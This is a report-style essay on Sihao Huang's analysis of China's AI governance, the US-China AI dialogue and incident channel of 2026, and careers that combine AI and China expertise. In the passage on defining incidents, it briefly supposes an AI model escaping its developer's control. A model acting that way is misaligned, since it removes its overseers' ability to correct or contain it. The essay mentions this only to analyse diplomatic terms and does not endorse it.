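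In October 2023 Huang noticed that the official English version of a Chinese document used "security" where earlier ones had used "safety". He thought this might mean a shift towards practical concerns. The change was weak evidence, since TC260 published an "AI Safety Governance Framework" in English less than a year later. English speakers have also switched between the words, as when Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

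### AI and repression

Huang also worries about how much control AI could give the Party. He cites as evidence *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), a study of facial recognition in China. The economists gathered news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020. They searched almost three million government contracts and found 28,023 in which police and other security bodies bought from facial-recognition companies. They also collected the software registrations of the 7,837 Chinese facial-recognition companies.

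Security agencies bought more facial recognition in the three months after local unrest. That alone does not show that unrest caused the purchases, because a fast-growing city might have both more protests and more money for cameras. Beraja and colleagues therefore used weather to test for a causal effect, since heavy rain, for instance, may keep protesters at home but should have little direct effect on what the police buy. When they looked only at the differences in unrest that weather could explain, they found a similar increase in purchases.

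They used the weather again to test whether the technology worked. Weather that normally encourages protest led to less unrest where the police had already built up more facial recognition. Systems bought by banks, hospitals and schools had no such effect, so general wealth or technical sophistication is less likely to explain the result.

The companies benefited too. Beraja and colleagues looked at each company's first security contract from a place with above-median unrest in the previous quarter. Within two years the company had produced about ten more pieces of software, an increase of 48.6 per cent, and some of the extra products were for commercial customers. It also became three times as likely to start exporting. They found no sign that companies without contracts suffered. They suggest the companies with contracts gained from government data as well as money.

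This is good evidence that repression and innovation can reinforce each other, at least for one technology. Beraja and colleagues explicitly do not claim that AI is the main source of China's political stability, or repression the main source of its progress in AI. A possible weakness is that police who get better at tracking protesters may also get better at keeping protests out of the news, which would look like a fall in unrest. The economists reply that Chinese censors have generally not targeted reports of local unrest.

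Huang took the argument much further. Xi has to keep officials and police reasonably satisfied because he needs them to carry out his orders. If machines did their work, Huang said, the number of people a dictator must please could fall almost to zero. The study offers a little support for this, since agencies that bought more facial recognition later hired fewer police. But they also hired a larger share of skilled desk staff, so they still depended on people to run the system.

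### What Beijing wants from other countries

On 18 October 2023, Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative at a forum for the countries in China's Belt and Road infrastructure programme. Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park two weeks later. In *Beijing's Vision of Global AI Governance*, a guest column for the newsletter ChinaTalk, Huang found three aims in the initiative.

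First, China wants every country to have an equal right to develop and use AI. It makes this demand partly to oppose American export controls and partly to win support from poorer countries. It also wants negotiations to take place at the United Nations, where those countries have more influence than in the G7. Huang thought the argument was self-serving but powerful, and he urged Western governments to respond by offering poorer countries safe access to AI.

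The second is sovereignty. Beijing wants to regulate AI according to its own "national conditions" and objects to using AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in another country's affairs. Huang told 80,000 Hours that China was, in effect, asking to be left alone to apply socialist values.

The third aim is security, where Huang saw the best chance of cooperation. The initiative calls for testing systems according to their risk, preventing terrorists from obtaining AI, and keeping it under human control. He recommended that democracies concentrate on these shared dangers and leave disputes over ethics to smaller groups such as the G7.

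A UNESCO declaration that China signed in 2021 had already given reason for caution about such documents. It called for an end to mass surveillance with AI, which would have outlawed China's own practices. Huang said that he had seen no costly signals from Chinese officials, meaning actions that give up something valuable for the sake of safety, and that American labs had not sent many either.

Since then China has stayed close to the same three aims. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang presented a global action plan for AI in Shanghai and proposed a new world organisation for AI cooperation. The plan combines help with infrastructure for developing countries, respect for national sovereignty, and risk assessment. It fits Huang's reading well, but it is not binding.

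### Who decides?

According to Huang, the biggest mistake that Western officials make about China is to treat it as a single actor. He named four competing bodies:

- The CAC has the strongest regulatory powers and cares most about information.
- The Ministry of Science and Technology is relatively sympathetic to safety, and sent its vice-minister, Wu Zhaohui, to Bletchley.
- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology wants businesses to adopt AI. It oversees CAICT and also manages the national chip fund.
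- The National Development and Reform Commission, a powerful economic planning agency, has a role in developing AI that overlaps with the science ministry's.

Officials at several of these bodies told visitors that their own body was the one in charge of AI. Huang concluded that Chinese policy was still easy to influence. He borrowed an analogy from Sheehan, who has described how Chinese state media once treated climate change as a Western excuse to hold back poor countries. The Chinese government changed its position as smog covered the capital and green technology began to look profitable.

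The rivalry may help explain why the generative AI rule became milder. The CAC issued the draft alone, but six other agencies joined it in issuing the final version, including the planning commission and the industry and science ministries. But Huang probably exaggerated the confusion. In 2023, Sheehan had already called the CAC the clear leader, though he expected its position to weaken as regulation moved beyond online content. The CAC has remained central to new rules since then.

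### What Huang proposed

Huang's first proposal was a Chinese counterpart to the AI safety institutes that Britain, the United States and others were setting up to test models. He imagined a body under the science or industry ministry that would coordinate safety rules and give foreign governments a point of contact.

China got something like this in February 2025, when a group of its universities, laboratories and think tanks launched the China AI Safety and Development Association in Paris. The association gives foreign institutes a point of contact and brings together many of China's leading experts. But it is a network of existing organisations and cannot compel companies to act, so it meets the diplomatic part of Huang's request better than the regulatory part.

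He also wanted Chinese companies to accept an expanded version of the voluntary commitments that American developers had made to the White House, such as testing models for dangers and sharing information about risks with the government. Each side would learn from the other and do more if the other did more. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed safety commitments through an industry alliance that CAICT helps lead. These resemble the American commitments but came from a separate Chinese process rather than the exchange Huang had in mind.

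Signing also requires little sacrifice. Moonshot's decision to weaken Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking capabilities is better evidence. It is closer to the kind of signal Huang was looking for, one that requires a real sacrifice, although it came from a company rather than the state.

A third proposal was to make the two countries' standards similar. Huang argued that if both already tested models the same way, they could quickly turn their standards into an agreement once politicians were ready. He thought Chinese scholars were unusually open to foreign ideas, and noted that people drafting proposals for a national AI law were reading American policy and meeting Western researchers.

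Huang expected China to pass an AI law eventually, unless Beijing came to fear that it would slow development. He was right to add the condition. The State Council, China's cabinet, had listed an AI law in its plans for 2023 and 2024 but left it out in 2025. Legislators instead amended the Cybersecurity Law to include an article on AI, which took effect in January 2026, and regulators continued to write narrower rules.

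In April 2026, China issued rules for human-like AI services, such as companion chatbots. The December 2025 draft required providers to remind people to take a break after two hours of continuous use and to have a human take over if a user spoke of suicide. These requirements protect users and have little to do with censorship. But like China's earlier rules, the new ones cover services for the public and barely regulate the development of powerful models.

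### Unofficial and official talks

Huang put a lot of hope in track two dialogues, which are meetings between people from different countries who do not currently work for their governments. Track one talks are official, and track 1.5 talks include both officials and non-officials. Brookings had run track two meetings on military AI for four or five years. Another series brought together Chinese, American and British scientists, who called in 2023 for developers to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

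At these meetings, participants can spread ideas, work out the details of a policy before governments take it up, and learn whom to call in a crisis. Huang was helping to run one but would not discuss it. The meetings' influence is hard to measure, partly because they are private, but developers have clearly not adopted the scientists' target of a third.

Official talks made little progress at first. American and Chinese officials discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In 2025 Helen Toner, a specialist on AI and China at Georgetown University, said the two governments were still "barely talking".

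During Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the US and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to open a channel for AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. Huang had asked for almost the same arrangement, a standing relationship in which each side knows whom to contact when something goes wrong.

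Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House did not define what counts as an incident under the agreement. An American official might think of a model that escapes its developer's control, while a Chinese official might also think of one that spreads subversive material. The word *ānquán*, which means both "safety" and "security", would cover both cases.

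The two governments used different names for the technology. The White House announced that both leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term. But the Chinese statement quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) calls the new forum the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, immediately wrote that the talks must not "drift toward global governance", according to Stan. That limit is hard to reconcile with Huang's hope that countries would one day decide together whether to start an intelligence explosion, but it does not rule out his more modest aims, such as similar standards and a working hotline.

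Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. But AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him saying at one point that the agreement covered "any military decisions" made by AI, and at another that it covered "major" operations.

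The difference matters for the danger Huang described, that a weapon reacting within a second could start a war by mistake. The broad version would prohibit such a weapon from acting alone. Under the narrow version, both countries could deploy it, because each shot would be a minor action even if it led to a major exchange.

China's public account is even vaguer. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) carries a report by the state news agency Xinhua in which Xi calls for coordination on AI's security risks and for AI to remain under human control, but the report does not mention a military agreement. According to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), neither government has explained how the pledge will work. There are no inspections and there is no shared text, so each side must rely almost entirely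 on the other's word.

Huang warned in 2024 that AI diplomacy was in a "honeymoon period" and that governments could end up talking for the sake of talking. A good early test of the talks would be whether the two sides can write down what counts as an incident and then report one that embarrasses them.

Some sceptics worry more about the products China sells than about empty talks. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research group, argued in March 2026 that China exports state control along with its AI models. Sheehan had similarly predicted in 2023 that China's rules would become default settings in its technology exports and could affect, for instance, the output of language models in Indonesia.

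Open-weight models make Chinese censorship both more likely to spread and easier to undo. People adopt these models quickly because they are free, and many users will never notice which subjects a model was trained to avoid. But a company with enough skill can retrain them, as the American company Perplexity did in 2025 when it released a version of DeepSeek's R1 that would discuss subjects censored in China.

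## Careers for people who understand both AI and China

The case for a career that combines AI and China is based on Huang's example, the knowledge his analysis required, and advice that 80,000 Hours and others have published since 2018. His interview with 80,000 Hours has no segment on careers, and he does not argue in it that people who understand both subjects are scarce. He came closest when discussing track two dialogues, where he said that the Chinese government had little capacity to think rigorously about AI safety, so a community of informed people in several countries could do a lot for cooperation.

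### Huang's route

Huang comes from Guangzhou, grew up in Singapore and has family in Taiwan. As a boy he taught himself electrical engineering and built circuit boards in his bedroom, as Campbell recounts in *From modeling quantum devices to political systems*. His family moved to the United States when he was 14. He then co-founded Aphelion Orbitals, a company that designed small satellite modules, and at 17 he was meeting Defense Department officials. He found managing people and a business harder than the engineering, and decided to go to college.

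Huang studied physics and electrical engineering at MIT, with a minor in political science. He worked on superconducting quantum processors and then, according to Schwarzman College's *Sihao Huang* (2022), used ideas from statistical physics to study polarisation in elections. He also spent a year at Oxford studying social movements and AI surveillance, according to Marshall Scholarship's *Sihao Huang*.

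Huang spent the 2022–23 academic year in Beijing on a Schwarzman Scholarship, researching industrial policy. ChatGPT came out that autumn, and he watched Chinese officials scramble to respond. He then won a Marshall Scholarship, began a doctorate in politics at Oxford and took a RAND fellowship on semiconductor policy. Oxford's Department of Politics and International Relations still listed him as a doctoral student in 2026.

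Huang still does engineering. He reverse engineers chips with a metallurgical microscope from eBay, because he finds it easier to think about a policy when he can hold the thing it regulates. In college he wanted to speed up AI, and he grew bacteria in the hope of building biological neural networks. He later decided that he could do more good by helping AI's development go well.

Few people can copy the early part of Huang's route. He spent his childhood in China and Singapore, which gave him a head start that an engineer who grew up in Ohio would need years to make up. His career is good evidence of what someone can do with knowledge of both AI and China, but it shows little about how easily others could acquire that knowledge.

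### What the combination adds

A lawyer can check that Nvidia's H20 chip falls below the American licensing thresholds, but it takes some engineering knowledge to see that the chip's fast memory still makes it good at running models. Comparing the Chinese internet regulator's draft rule on generative AI with the final one takes enough Chinese to notice that a requirement for accurate data became a requirement to try to make the data accurate, and enough familiarity with the ministries to guess who wanted the change.

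Jeffrey Ding, who translates Chinese writing on AI for his newsletter ChinAI, has described a mistake he made that shows how analysis can go wrong without enough engineering knowledge. In an early paper, he scored China's AI potential at about half of America's, using the number of mobile phone users as a rough measure of how much data each country had. He told Wiblin and Harris (2020), in *Jeff Ding on China, its AI dream, and what we get wrong*, that the number of phone users has no real bearing on which country will do better at self-driving cars. When he later testified to the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, he divided AI into layers, such as the basic software and the finished products, and asked who led in each.

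Legal training helps too. *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* (Yablonskaya, 2026) covers an opinion from China's Supreme People's Court under which a provider of AI software is liable for harm only if it was at fault. The part that matters most for AI agents appears only in the official commentary, which says that developers and providers owe more care as their systems become more autonomous. Yablonskaya studied law in Chinese at Fudan University in Shanghai and heads the legal department of an AI company.

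### How the advice has changed

In 2018 Benjamin Todd and Brian Tse wrote an article for 80,000 Hours that added "China specialist" to its recommended careers. The revised version is titled *Improving China-Western coordination on global catastrophic risks*. They wrote mainly for people in effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence to look for the most effective ways of doing good. Its organisations wanted to understand China better but struggled to find people who could help.

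They wanted at least ten people with three or more years of relevant study or life in China, about four of them working on AI, and thought thirty or more people should seriously try the path to reach that goal. They recommended it especially to people who were better at humanities than at quantitative subjects, which is nearly the opposite of Huang's profile.

In 2020 Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours admitted that readers had taken up the idea but struggled to work out what to do next. He asked Ding, who said the first decision was whether to learn Mandarin. Ding did roughly 60 per cent of his own reading on Chinese AI in Mandarin. He compared relying on English coverage to following Silicon Valley through the German magazine *Der Spiegel*, which might have three correspondents there. But he knew people who did well by reading the best English work closely, and he thought either approach could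 succeed. He also advised choosing a narrow subject and studying the general research on it as well as the Chinese part.

The newer guide, 80,000 Hours' *China-related AI safety and governance*, first appeared in 2022 and focuses on AI. It argues that safe development may need unprecedented cooperation between countries, that China and the United States will not cooperate without deliberate effort, and that few people are working on the problem. It also says that interest in AI safety is growing in China, and that people who leave the field can use the same knowledge elsewhere.

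In this guide, 80,000 Hours is more cautious than in the earlier one, recommending the path only "sometimes" and describing its own research as shallow. To have a large effect, a person must be able to influence an important decision and judge it well. AI must also turn out to matter a great deal, and the problem of cooperation must be solvable but not resolve on its own. If these four conditions were independent and each had a 50 per cent chance, all would hold about 6 per cent of the time. 80,000 Hours gives no such figure, but it expects the typical person on this path to have little impact. It recommends the path because success could matter enormously.

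These are the main roles it describes:

| Role | Useful background | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Safety researcher at a Chinese AI company | Strong research record, good Chinese, patience | The work may simply speed up AI |
| Governance researcher at a Chinese university or think tank | Technical degree from a top Chinese university, often Chinese citizenship | Most employers have ties to the state |
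| Policy or compliance adviser at a Chinese AI company | Law or policy, with some technical knowledge | The role may mostly serve the company |
| Policy adviser at an American or British AI company | Knowledge of China and contacts there | Companies rarely advertise such posts |
| China analyst at an American or British think tank | Mandarin and a degree in international relations, security or China studies | A few posts need a security clearance |
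| Translator of work on AI | Experience with technical texts | Full-time work is hard to find |

80,000 Hours says it has not investigated China-focused jobs in the American, British or European governments. This is the largest omission, because officials there write the export controls and conduct the official talks.

### Are such people scarce?

80,000 Hours estimates that about 100 people were working full-time on AI coordination between China and the West in 2021. It guessed that fewer than 1,000 people worked on AI governance worldwide, and that fewer than a tenth of them worked on China–West coordination. It based the second guess on two organisations, where 3 of 60 staff worked on China.

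That is weak evidence. Even if those 60 people were a random sample of the field, the true share could be anywhere from about 1 to 14 per cent, or 10 to 140 people. They were not a random sample, and including the China programmes of Washington think tanks might have raised the count. The figure is also five years old, and AI governance has grown a great deal since.

Language study follows a similar pattern. According to the 2018 guide, three times as many American college students take French as Chinese. The ratio was nearly the same in the Modern Language Association's 2021 count, with about 135,000 students of French and 46,000 of Chinese. Both languages had lost students since 2016. The number of Americans studying in China fell much further, from more than 11,000 in 2018–19 to fewer than 500 in 2022–23, after the pandemic, according to the annual Open Doors survey. It has since recovered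 somewhat.

These figures leave out people who learned Chinese at home, as many of the field's best-known analysts did. They also don't measure demand for the elite programmes, which is strong. In the year Huang won his Schwarzman place, the programme chose 151 scholars from nearly 3,000 applicants, according to MIT Physics. So a year in Beijing is not all that rare on an ambitious graduate's CV. Technical training is probably rarer among these graduates, though the only hint is that MIT had produced just 29 Schwarzman Scholars since the programme began in 2015.

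Governments seem short of technical staff, but the 2026 departures from the White House are weak evidence of a shortage of candidates, and even weaker evidence of a shortage of people who know China. In June 2026, Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported that the AI adviser David Sacks had left for an advisory council, that his colleague Sriram Krishnan was about to leave, and that the national cyber director was losing his head of policy. These were general technology posts, and the departures came amid disputes over who should run AI policy.

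The 80,000 Hours estimate doesn't show whether the field is small because few people are qualified or because few employers are hiring. In its guide, 80,000 Hours doubts that research groups have room for many full-time China staff, which suggests that hiring is partly the reason. The most likely shortage is of people who have engineering skills, know Chinese and can win a government's trust, since each requirement rules out many people who meet the others.

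### Clearances and suspicion

Trust is the hardest requirement to plan for. Only American citizens can get a US security clearance, and close ties to China can disqualify even them. Helen Toner of Georgetown University has suggested that long stays in China, or close and continuing contact with Chinese nationals, make a clearance harder to get. 80,000 Hours has heard that just visiting the country could rule a person out of some Western government jobs. Yet its 2018 guide says that gaining a general understanding of Chinese language and culture probably takes at least a year in China. The best preparation for this work can therefore rule people out of some of the most influential jobs.

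Experience in China does not always rule out a government career. The Boren Awards, which pay for language study by Americans who want to work in the federal government, list China among their preferred countries. Matthew Pottinger reported from Beijing between 1998 and 2005 and became deputy national security adviser in 2019. But Pottinger left China when relations were much better, and work for a foreign newspaper is less likely to hurt a clearance application than work for a Chinese laboratory. Anyone who wants a job that requires a clearance should ask people at the agency they hope to join before moving to Beijing. Most of the think-tank jobs that 80,000 Hours describes do not require one.

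People of Chinese descent face an additional burden. Ding, who was three when his family left Shanghai for Iowa, told Wiblin and Harris that when he briefed American generals, some reacted as if he were part of a Chinese influence campaign. At Peking University, people judged his Mandarin more harshly than his white classmates', though they also trusted him with more information. Investigations of researchers with ties to China rose sharply in early 2025, according to the law firm Nixon Peabody, as reported by 80,000 Hours.

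China also creates barriers to these careers. In 2021 it imposed sanctions on the Mercator Institute for China Studies, Europe's leading think tank on China, and barred people on the sanctions list from travelling to the country. Its secrecy law makes it risky for foreigners to handle sensitive government information, and Chinese citizens who study abroad for more than six months may become ineligible for certain police jobs.

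A 2014 study by Calvert Jones, which Ding cited, found evidence against the assumption behind this suspicion, that time abroad weakens loyalty. American students came back from a period abroad prouder of their own country but less willing to accept a conflict with their host country. That is close to what a government should want in a negotiator. However, the study covered short stays and cannot rule out the rare spy that security officers worry about.

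### The chance of doing harm

Someone who joins a Chinese AI company to make its models safer may mainly help the company catch up, and so intensify the race. A person acting alone can also do lasting damage, for example by publishing something dangerous or embarrassing an official who was willing to talk. 80,000 Hours advises people to build a network of experienced colleagues and to avoid acting alone even when they feel sure.

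That advice does not address the more basic problem that research on controlling models also helps censors. Huang warned 80,000 Hours that censorship and safety, which coincide for now, might diverge. Methods developed to teach a model to refuse requests for weapons would also work for teaching it to refuse questions about Tiananmen Square. Testing models for dangerous abilities carries less of this risk, because a censor has little use for the results.

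### Does machine translation make Mandarin unnecessary?

By 2020 Ding was starting every translation with Google Translate and correcting it line by line. He thought someone who knew no Chinese would soon be able to read the best English work, pick out a document and have a machine translate it. AI models have improved greatly since then, so being able to read Chinese documents is worth much less on its own. They can also explain technical concepts such as memory bandwidth to a linguist, so the engineer's advantage has shrunk too.

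Judgement about words is harder to replace. 80,000 Hours found that early translators of "effective altruism" chose a phrase that suggested great self-sacrifice and sounded like a political ideology, and that one translation of "existential risk" closely resembled the Chinese title of the video game *Resident Evil*. A good model today could probably catch both problems, but somebody has to think to ask, and to know which documents are worth translating. In a private meeting, a participant who speaks Chinese can also talk to people over dinner without an interpreter.

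According to the 2018 guide, spoken Chinese will probably stay worth learning despite translation apps, because many people in China speak no English and a foreigner who speaks Chinese makes friends there more easily. The guide describes the value of learning written Chinese as less certain. It estimates that an English speaker needs 6 to 18 months of full-time study to hold a conversation, and several years to write formal Chinese. A specialist who already has a technical career should probably learn enough to hold a conversation and leave most formal writing to software.

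### Ways in

Engineers can start with a policy fellowship. Huang held RAND's Technology and Security Policy Fellowship. It has also gone to Ashley Lin, who studies how effective export controls are and the supply of chips during a conflict over Taiwan, according to The Wire China's *Ashley Lin*. She had already worked at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and the US military's Southern Command, according to Foundation for American Innovation's *Ashley Lin*. Sichen Chao, now a technical analyst at RAND, came from a science policy fellowship at the Institute for Defense Analyses, where he supported research for the White House.

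China specialists have more direct routes into government. Howard Wang worked as an analyst for the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, joined RAND, and then was a China policy adviser at the Pentagon from 2024 to 2025, according to RAND's *Howard Wang*. Ryan Fedasiuk moved from CSET to the State Department to advise on Chinese technology, on a CSET-sponsored fellowship. His profile, CNAS's *Ryan Fedasiuk*, is undated, so applicants should check whether that fellowship still runs. In Britain, the Centre for the Governance of AI offers fellowships, and Yablonskaya will start one in 2027.

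People who need to learn Chinese can apply for a Schwarzman Scholarship at Tsinghua University or a Yenching Scholarship at Peking University, both of which also accept Chinese citizens. According to the 2018 guide, a year of ordinary language courses in Beijing cost roughly $18,000 to $20,000, including living expenses, and about half that in a cheaper city such as Xi'an. Since October 2025, China has offered a K visa, which lets foreign scientists and engineers work there more flexibly and stay longer.

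People can also start without an employer's permission. Ding publishes a translation every week, and he thinks the same approach would work for Chinese writing on cybersecurity or foreign policy. The audience can be tiny. He once aimed a podcast at about fifty government officials who wanted to know about AI policy in depth.
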